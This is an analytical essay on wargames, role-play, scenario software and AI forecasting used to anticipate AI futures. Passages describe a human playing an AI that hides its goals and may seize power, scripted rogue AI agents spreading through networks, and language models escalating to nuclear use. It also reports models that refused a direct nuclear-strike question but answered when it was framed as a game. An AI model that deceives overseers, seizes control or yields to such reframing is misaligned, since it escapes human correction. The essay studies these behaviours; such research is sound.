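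Some games end well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals, and that pausing before reaching the top of the technology tree often helped. Pausing at that stage differs from delaying deployment because nobody yet has a finished system to give up.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper using their own recollections. They had also shared lessons for years, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They recruited players largely by word of mouth. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI, and 21 of the 43 games were in Britain. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do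 so. This probably made the moves more realistic, but it also means that most groups had heard the same arguments about AI races before they played.

### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's exercises are more tightly scripted, so players have less freedom. In its "Day After AGI" series, ten to sixteen people typically act as a committee of senior officials advising the American president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The method predates the current interest in AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before turning to information warfare.

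Players receive a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead and discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. A notetaker records which questions divided the group and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had. Researchers then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from players, so even busy officials can take part.

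RAND calls these tabletop exercises, but they are closer to decision games in one respect, because the second turn is written in advance. Players can't prevent its events, whatever they decide in the first turn. Every group faces the same events, which makes the runs easier to compare, but nobody learns whether a recommendation would have worked.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a role-play game with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

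The players' main difficulty was that the right response to one culprit would be disastrous if another were responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the AI agents had acted alone, they needed China's help to shut down networks before the agents spread. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating infected data centres and protecting military communications. Many also wanted a channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, which diplomats would have to set up before a crisis.

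Players agreed less about whether to involve the public. In two of the runs, some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players, who included business and civil-society leaders and former officials, warned that workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining schemes could respond, and that income-tax revenue would fall just as governments needed to spend more. An internal AI tool synthesised the notes,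 which researchers then reviewed.

A wider synthesis from RAND also covers 26 games, from June 2025 to February 2026. It draws on five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control, and is about preparing for a period in which legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all break down. Both syntheses include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so they probably share some games and we can't add the two totals.

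The programme as a whole is much bigger than Intelligence Rising. Rich Girven, who works on it at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, totalling over 1,400 hours of players' time. That implies 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

### Officials in Berlin, The Hague and Paris

RAND's European branch used the same method for exercises with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. It worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 officials acted as a Cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

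In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who act against the company must also admit their own mistake. In the second turn, a competing model with the same abilities and few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download. The government can't restrict this model by withdrawing funding or calling a single operator.

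The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no threshold for deciding. This observation of what the players did is better evidence than a list of what they thought they would need. A real Cabinet might lose time in the same way, and agreeing on a threshold beforehand would be an easy remedy.

Many of the other conclusions follow closely from the scripts.

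| Exercise | What the script contained | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | An attack by an unknown culprit | Faster ways to identify the culprit |
| Viral Uplift | The release of an AI-designed virus | Better biological surveillance |
| FlowGPT | A government dependent on the developer's own account of the risks | Independent experts to assess AI models |

These wishes may be sensible, but they don't show which threat deserves the most money. If RAND had written a scenario about an AI-driven bank run, the players would no doubt have asked for better financial monitoring. The exercises are more useful for finding what is missing once a government has decided to prepare for a particular crisis.

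Smith and colleagues sensibly suggest repeating the Robot Insurgency scenario with groups that can quickly identify the attacker. If these groups hesitate just as long, faster attribution may not be worth the effort.

### Giving the AI a player

The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency follow a script and never communicate. Several players wanted to know the agents' motives, but there were none to discover. In the tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a person plays the AI. That player can make promises, hide a plan and exploit a dispute between the US and China, so the other players have to decide how far to trust an AI whose goals they can't see.

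Having a person play the AI suits the question about automated research particularly well, because managers depend on what AI systems report once those systems do most of the work. A script can state that an AI is deceiving people, but a player has to think of a lie that the others will believe. The drawback is that a player brings human motives and perhaps ideas from fiction such as *The Terminator*. She may seize power only because she expected an AI to do so, or because it seemed more fun than helping with the research. A language model could also play the AI, but it has been trained on the same fiction.

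### Patterns in the world, the players or the rules

The same outcome may recur across games because the world works that way, because the players believe it does, or because the rules encourage it.

Much of what happens in Intelligence Rising follows from its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The finding that governments act too late is therefore hardly independent of the design. The limit on policy actions has a similar effect, however skilled the players are. Suppose AI research accelerates, so that new technologies cause one problem in the first turn, then two, four and eight, while a government can solve two per turn. The government keeps up for two turns, but has two unsolved problems after the third and eight after the fourth.

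Some differences between countries also reflect the game's rules. The facilitators made it harder for the American government to nationalise a company by requiring extra dice rolls for opposition in Congress or the courts. They then observed that China nationalises its companies more easily, and that this helps it to coordinate. The assumption behind the rule is reasonable, but the game's results are not independent evidence for it.

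Other patterns probably reflect what players believe. The facilitators noticed that players usually portrayed China's government as careful about AI safety and more predictable than America's. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, provided Western countries kept their autonomy. But most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Their behaviour therefore gives some evidence of how Westerners interested in AI imagine the Chinese government, but very little of how that government would act.

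RAND's games show the influence of beliefs even more directly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have achieved it. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. All the players had the same briefing, so their disagreement must have come largely from their existing beliefs.

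Reports on these games sometimes present an untested belief as a finding. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses. It reports that hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This may well be true, but the games couldn't test how people would respond to the messages, because all the players acted as senior officials and none played the audience.

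Players' beliefs are still worth recording when the players would make the decisions in a real crisis. If several groups of officials assume within an hour that China is behind a cyberattack, a real committee might do the same, and it would help to know that in advance. This argument is stronger for RAND's officials than for students playing the president.

We may also learn something about the world from the games. A rule can be realistic, and people may not see its consequences until they play. Real companies compete, governments have limited attention, and AI companies keep secrets. Espionage and secret research also came up in the free-form games, before the designers gave teams a score for cyber power. The structured rules can't have caused that, although the designers were already running the games and may have influenced them.

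Comparing games by different designers offers a further check on their results. Hastily negotiated agreements tend to fail at the end of Intelligence Rising, and Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the FlowGPT crisis. One game was about a race and the other about crime, and the players had different jobs, so the similar results make it more credible that countries should negotiate before an emergency. That advice is probably familiar to diplomats, though, and neither game shows that countries would keep an agreement made in advance.

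Designers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. Suppose companies race in 90% of games when each team has its own way of winning, but in only 60% when all the teams win or lose together. With 20 games of each kind, the difference would be about 2.3 times its standard error, just enough to distinguish it from chance. The three facilitators needed four years to run that many games, but RAND could do it within a year. The result would still apply only to the kinds of people who played.

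A similar comparison may already be possible between Intelligence Rising games played with and without the "policy tree", which the designers introduced in 2023 and based on newer research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their study to keep the rules consistent. If governments acted earlier in those games, players in the older ones may have been slow mainly because they couldn't think of good policies. If governments were just as late, a lack of ideas was probably not the main problem.

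### Do players learn, or are they persuaded?

Games can also be useful training, even if their outcomes predict nothing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players became more willing to consider very large changes from AI, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and less confident that good intentions would be enough. These are the facilitators' impressions from conversations during and just after the games. When the study appeared, the team was working on a separate evaluation with surveys and interviews.

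Such an evaluation has to separate learning from persuasion. The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they themselves expected, partly so that players would conclude that real progress could be faster than they had thought. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they pointed this out in every debrief. The designers later found that the game's pace was closer to reality than their own forecasts, but they couldn't have known that when they chose it. A player who left in 2020 expecting rapid progress had experienced it vividly in the game but had received no new evidence for it.

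RAND's facilitators ask players at the end to reconsider their first decisions. This prompts good discussion but measures changes of mind poorly, because people who know an outcome tend to think they expected it. It would be better to survey players before and after the game, as deliberative polls do, and again six months later, along with a comparison group that only read the briefing. If both groups changed their minds equally, the two hours of role-play would have had no effect on opinions beyond that of the twenty minutes of reading.

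If the aim is to prepare officials for a crisis, researchers should also measure players' decisions rather than their opinions. They could give experienced players and newcomers an unfamiliar scenario and have judges assess their decisions without knowing which group is which. An official who has learned only that rogue AI agents were behind the last cyberattack might do worse than a newcomer when the next one comes from China.

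## Can AI systems write the scenarios and play the parts?

Games like Intelligence Rising are slow to repeat, and every game has different players. A language model can play both sides of a crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, with instructions that differ only in the condition a researcher wants to test. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI systems to write scenarios, play roles and make forecasts.

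### Polyscene's eight outcomes

Workshop participants usually write a handful of scenarios, and nobody can be sure what they left out. Polyscene, software built by Abdelwahed and colleagues, searches for scenarios systematically. It is a planner, a program that finds sequences of actions allowed by a set of rules, rather than a language model.

1. She lists the actors, what each of them wants, and every action they can take, with the conditions it requires.
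2. She chooses the drivers, the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another.
3. She describes the starting situation and sets a budget, the largest number of events that a story may contain.
4. The program looks for stories in which actors have a reason for what they do, the events are connected, and the ending differs from what people expected.
5. It returns one story for each combination of driver values that it can reach.

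The last step produces the variety by treating stories with the same ending as one, even if they reach it by different routes. The analyst then doesn't have to read many versions of the same outcome, such as a war.

For their main example, Abdelwahed and colleagues started from the situation on 1 January 2021 and asked which of six countries might go to war with one another. The countries form 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. Limited to five events, Polyscene reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs fought in at least one story. By January 2026, three of those five had fought in reality (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

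Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But a regular newspaper reader in 2020 would probably have named the same three pairs. The researchers also knew about the wars when they published the exercise, and they present it as an illustration rather than a separate test. They didn't compare Polyscene's scenarios with a set written by people.

Some of the stories reach the right outcome through an odd sequence of events. In the Ukraine story, the Ukrainians appeal to Iran for help and threaten Russia, which then attacks. In a shipping example, Polyscene correctly predicted that ships would avoid the Panama Canal, but it gave the cause as a blockage instead of drought. It couldn't predict that the shipping company Maersk would move cargo across Panama by rail, because the rules contained no railway.

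The same limit would apply to scenarios about automated AI research. Polyscene could find a combination that a group had overlooked, such as early automation alongside international cooperation, which is missing from GO-Science's set. But the analyst would have to decide beforehand whether automation speeds up progress, and the program could not produce any consequence she hadn't written a rule for.

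### More ideas, but perhaps the same ones

Language models don't need such rules, and their training text includes material about railways. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether a language model could help people think of a new product's effects. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams discussed a chatbot companion and others a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, further ideas, real incidents or help with grouping their notes. Experts then rated every benefit, risk and precaution the teams had listed.

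| Product | Team | Ideas | Plausibility of risks (1–5) | Novelty of risks (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | With AI | 242 | 3.86 | 1.83 |
| Chatbot companion | Without AI | 163 | 3.56 | 1.80 |
| Kidney allocation | With AI | 138 | 3.70 | 1.80 |
| Kidney allocation | Without AI | 98 | 3.65 | 1.70 |

AI clearly helped with the chatbot, where the ideas were more numerous and mostly better, though about equally creative. With the kidney system, it increased the number of ideas but improved few of the ratings. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI is less useful for subjects that require deep expertise.

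That explanation is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. The hundreds of ideas the experts rated came from only ten teams, one for each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI use. One former nurse on a team could have changed the kidney results.

The workshops are better evidence about how people want to use such a tool. In earlier trials, participants found automatic suggestions intrusive. They preferred to think of their own ideas first, then turn to AI when they were stuck or had tedious work to do, such as sorting notes. One participant observed that people examined the AI's suggestions less critically when time was short, which is also when they used it most.

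None of this settles whether AI makes scenarios more varied. Govers and colleagues measured novelty one idea at a time, and an idea can look novel in every workshop even if every team got it from the same model. Suppose ten teams each list ten ideas. Without AI, they might produce 100 different ideas. If each team instead takes five of its ideas from a model that always suggests the same five, the total falls to 55, even though no single list looks less original.

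The evidence is mixed. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks the AI suggested mostly concerned flaws in the model itself, while people thought more about society and the long term. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which help from language models made human forecasters 23% more accurate without making their forecasts less diverse. But those forecasters estimated probabilities for questions someone else had chosen, whereas a scenario writer has to choose the events.

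In a direct test, 20 groups of people and 20 runs of a model would write scenarios about automated AI research. Judges who didn't know the source would record the causes and endings in each, and count how many differed. The researchers should repeat the test with several models, because 20 runs of one model may be more like 20 drafts by the same author than the work of 20 different groups.

### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

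In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had a language model play the governments of eight countries over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method and repeats part of the experiment. Each country chose from a fixed list of actions, and another language model worked out how the world had changed. The researchers scored each action from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Several models tended to escalate.

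Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers replaced the models long ago.

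Payne, who works at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident.

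At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

A War on the Rocks commentary describes games that went very differently. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and language models decided what each side wanted and did. The models avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, when the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

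The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't explain why their results differ from Payne's. Their players had no set goals in the first two versions and could describe any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. Either difference could have affected the results. The national-security analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from writing about nuclear strategy, which covers coercion far more than de-escalation.

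### Is it the model or the game?

Payne's instructions may account for some of what he found. In the scenario, he told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and in every game of that type the models argued that they had to act before it was too late. Payne counts this as support for a theory about rising powers, but a model that repeats its instructions provides little evidence for it. RAND's players likewise provided little evidence about priorities when they asked for defences against the threat in their script.

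Deadlines raise a similar problem. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also had different plots. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plots.

A better design varies only the rules. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 simpler games, in which four models each played 20 under each of four sets of rules.

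| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% |
| More than two players | 81.3% |
| Players can communicate | 42.5% |
| Players know that the game lasts exactly ten periods | 100% |

The rules and the model both affected the results. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, compared with about 64% for the other three models combined. The effect of a known ending fits the suspicion that players of Intelligence Rising deployed unsafe AI partly because they had reached the final turn. But game theory textbooks explain why cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last, and the models may have been applying that explanation from their training data.

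A similar experiment could resolve the disagreement between Payne and War on the Rocks. Researchers would take one crisis and vary whether a side has an explicit objective and whether players choose from a menu. If each of four models played 20 games under each combination, this would also take 320 games. The table shows invented results for two of the models.

| Explicit objective | Moves | Model A uses nuclear weapons | Model B uses nuclear weapons |
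|---|---|---|---|
| No | Free-form | 10% | 10% |
| No | Menu | 10% | 50% |
| Yes | Free-form | 80% | 80% |
| Yes | Menu | 80% | 95% |

In this example, giving the models an objective makes both much more aggressive, while giving them a menu mainly affects model B. A researcher who ran only the first version would have thought both models peaceful, and one who ran only the last would have thought them hawkish.

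People would also need to play some of the same versions. If officials used nuclear weapons in 80% of the games with an objective, the models wouldn't be unusually aggressive. Testing Panda and Reddie's explanation would be harder, because it requires two models that differ only in whether their training data included writing about nuclear strategy. Only organisations that train models could produce such a pair.

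Even then, the results might apply only to games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models faced the same decision in different languages. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. A model that launches missiles in a game might therefore refuse to recommend a launch to a real president, or might recommend one only if the request were phrased differently.

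AI players could still be useful for studying automated AI research. War on the Rocks contributors argue that AI systems' decisions are worth studying in their own right because these systems will probably advise real decision-makers. In a game about a company like OpenBrain, the actual AI system could advise the managers, so nobody would have to imagine how it would behave.

### AI wins the Metaculus Cup

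AI forecasters have improved very quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

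The leading systems usually combine an ordinary language model with software that guides its research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one from the company FutureSearch. When asked how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040, the system started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing the number of cold viruses, the project's tight schedule, people's reluctance to use nasal sprays every day, and the lack of good data on colds.

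The Cup result is impressive but has limits. The questions covered events that would be settled by September, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Human entrants competed for shares of only $5,000, so some may not have spent much time on the contest. Although its author works with Preseen, another AI forecasting company, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

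A good record on these questions is also weak evidence that AI systems can predict what would happen if they took over most AI research. That question is conditional, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there think the systems have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters.

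Policymakers usually also want to know about causes, which are even harder to work out. Companies that automate their research might earn more afterwards, but perhaps only because rich companies automate first. A forecaster could predict their revenue correctly without knowing whether automation had increased it.

In the forecast about colds, for example, the system's explanation was that success by 2040 would be extraordinarily difficult "without transformative AI acceleration". Its 7% estimate therefore depends heavily on the probability it assigns to such an acceleration and the effects it predicts for medicine. Testing the system on short-term questions, such as next month's elections, would not check either judgement.

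Widespread use of AI forecasters could also make other methods less independent of one another. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI is flooding the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. If experts, superforecasters and traders all consult similar models, their forecasts will agree more often, but that agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

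### Getting the old stories back

Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction and speculation about the future of AI. Suppose a researcher asks one to write 100 scenarios about automated research, and 80 of them include a race with China and an AI that hides its goals. This could mean that such a future is likely, or that the model's training data included *AI 2027* and hundreds of articles about it. Running the model another 1,000 times would give a more precise estimate of how often these elements appear, but it would not show which explanation was right.

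Short-term forecasting partly avoids this problem, because a system that only repeats popular stories will lose points when events turn out differently. No such correction exists yet for scenarios about automated research. Researchers could at least test how much a particular story influences a model's scenarios by comparing them with those of a model whose training data ended before April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared. If the older model wrote about the race and the hidden goals just as often, *AI 2027* couldn't be the source, although earlier works, such as Bostrom's or *The Terminator*, still might be.

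## Which methods have done better in direct tests?

A direct test gives several methods the same questions and compares how often each was right once the answers are known. This isn't yet possible for long-range questions about AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts. AI surveys and *AI 2027* have partial track records, but on different questions. The available tests come from other subjects, including pay disputes, a takeover and the possible break-up of Canada.

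### Eight conflicts in disguise

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up a state electricity company, and managers at Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Contact's executives played the rival managers in an exercise, but ignored the result because it contradicted their expectations. One of them later said the exercise had predicted correctly and ignoring it had cost the company money.

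Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests role-play properly.

1. He collected real conflicts between a few parties with much at stake. Each had a short description, usually with the names and other details disguised.
2. Each description came with a list of three to six decisions that the parties might have made.
3. Game theorists read the material and chose the decision they considered most likely.
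4. Students with no special knowledge did the same, using only their own judgement.
5. Other students each received a role and a name badge, then met in groups and acted out the conflict, typically for up to an hour. Whatever the group decided counted as its forecast.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives results for eight conflicts, five from the first experiment and three new ones. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

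| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students in roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company and an unwelcome bidder | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
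| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee and manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over river water in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average, with each conflict counting equally | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by students using their judgement, 101 by game theorists and 105 by groups of students playing roles. A working-paper version, Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reports 357 forecasts by the students using their judgement and 102 by the game theorists, and gives an average of 32% for those students.

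Role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of role-players winning all eight would be 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. Green also found that the most common forecast among role-play groups was right in seven conflicts, while the most common among game theorists was right in three. The role-players' most common forecast was wrong only for the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands.

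This ranking would surprise many people. Green and a colleague asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, students and mediators, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students in roles. Experience didn't make the game theorists more accurate, as those with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time and the rest 29%.

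Structured analogies also did better than chance. In this method, an expert lists similar past conflicts and uses their outcomes to predict the new one. According to *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), experts who did this were right in 45% of their forecasts, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method.

### Did the experiment favour role-play?

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong thinks Green's test gave the game theorists an advantage. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he points out that they were volunteers who expected Green to publish their names, while many of the students took part because they happened to be in class. He also checked whether a single conflict was responsible for the result. When he removed each of the first five conflicts in turn, the role-players' average stayed between 56% and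 69%, and the game theorists' between 22% and 33%.

Armstrong was not independent of this research, though. He had run some of the role-plays and written several of the conflict descriptions. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. He acknowledges that researchers with a prior hypothesis may influence their participants, and would like someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work.

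He also influenced which conflicts counted. Green's first experiment had a sixth case, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a product. Game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts and role-players in 76%. Armstrong dropped the case because the customers on the other side never appeared, so there was no interaction to simulate, and Green later dropped it too. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion removed the only conflict in which game theorists did better. With the case included, game theorists average 37% over nine conflicts and role-players 63%, so the main result still holds.

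Other critics suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than the ones Green had chosen. So he looked up the types game theorists had tried to predict, such as disputes over shared resources, and added three matching cases. On these, the game theorists improved to 39%, largely because of the Iraqi–Syrian dispute, while the role-players scored 63%.

The experiments are still better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. In the first one, the game theorists spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that any of them built a formal model. A consultant with a month to study the parties' interests might do better.

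The fixed lists of answers are a bigger weakness. For six of the eight conflicts, somebody wrote the list after the conflict was over, so the true outcome was bound to be on it in some form. The role-players also saw the options before they started and knew they would have to match their decision to one of them. Real negotiators and forecasters have no such list, and forecasters may leave out the decision that the parties eventually make.

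Role-play also uses more people per forecast. In Green's thesis, 492 participants produced 105 role-play forecasts, nearly five people for each. Group size could therefore explain why role-play did better, but Green found that collaboration made no apparent difference to accuracy, which suggests that acting out the conflict matters more than the number of people. A stricter test would compare groups that act out a conflict with groups of the same size that only discuss it.

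### From a nurses' dispute to an AI race

Green's result should apply best to a single decision that a few parties negotiate, such as whether an AI company accepts a government's demand to suspend a system. The dispute between Iraq and Syria was of this kind. The two military dictatorships had massed troops on their border, and nine of the ten student groups correctly concluded that Syria would release more water. The students had never run a dictatorship, so players evidently don't need to resemble the people they represent.

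A race to automate AI research is a long series of such decisions, and each depends on the ones before it. If a role-play is right 62% of the time, its chance of getting five decisions in a row right is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. Running each decision about ten times and taking the most common result would raise that chance to 51%, at Green's rate of seven in eight. But a typical group playing Intelligence Rising plays the whole race only once, so Green's 62% can't be used to estimate how accurate the game's ending is.

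As with averaging forecasts, repeating an exercise with several groups helps little if they all make the same mistakes. The students knew roughly what a strike or a pay cut meant, but nobody has run a company whose AI systems do most of its research. Players may all wrongly assume, for example, that managers could check the work as fast as the AI produced it.

An unprecedented contest is also hard to predict with the other methods. Structured analogies need similar cases, and game theorists need to know what each side stands to gain. Role-play may therefore still be the best available way to predict how people would respond to one another, if an engineer supplies the technical facts and someone varies them between runs.

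RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises differ because all the players are on one side and the enemy's moves are scripted. The nearest comparison is the drug company's board, where role-players did much better than unaided students (76% against 34%) but slightly worse than game theorists, though a single case is very weak evidence.

Researchers could also test role-play directly on AI disputes, using ones that are still unresolved, as Green recommends. A team could pick ten current disputes between AI companies, governments and customers, list the possible decisions in each, run the role-plays, and publish the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Such a test might take a year, and nobody could suspect that hindsight had influenced the descriptions of the disputes.

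### Scenarios that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario planners' claim that imagining several futures makes people less overconfident (summarised in Econlib, 2006). He asked political experts to work through many ways Canada might break up and, separately, possible futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

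The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| The whole country breaks up | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100%, apart from rounding |

As with the conjunction fallacy, describing in detail how an outcome could come about makes it seem more likely, and the expert forgets to lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to match. Dividing each probability by their total of 1.58 makes them add up to 1 again, but it puts Canada's chance of staying together at 46% instead of the original 70%.

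The Brier score measures a forecast's error by taking the difference between the probability forecast for each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squaring it, and adding up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Canada stayed together, so the first forecast scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.14. The rescaled one scores about 0.43, which is three times as bad.

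Tetlock's experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't occur. The effect was strongest among "foxes", people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, who specialised in the subject. Foxes usually forecast better than the dogmatic "hedgehogs", but the hedgehogs did better in this exercise because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

This is a serious warning for anyone who reads a set of AI scenarios and then estimates how likely they are, but it doesn't show that scenarios are useless for planning. Canada stayed together, so an exercise about its break-up was likely to reduce accuracy. If the country had split, the same exercise might have improved the experts' accuracy. A fairer test would use many questions, some of which end in dramatic change and some of which don't.

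### Training forecasters to imagine more futures

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, each lasting about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught them to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake that Tetlock, a member of the research team, had found earlier. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

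The table gives average Brier scores in the first year for forecasts made within a week of a question opening. Lower is better.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, but shown other people's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, scenario training was better than none and probability training was better still. The benefit of scenario training was small, and among teams it disappeared by the last week before a question closed, when untrained teams scored 0.22 and scenario-trained teams 0.24. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year. Choosing good forecasters mattered much more than either kind of training. In the second year, teams of the previous year's best forecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, compared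 with 0.46 for untrained people working alone.

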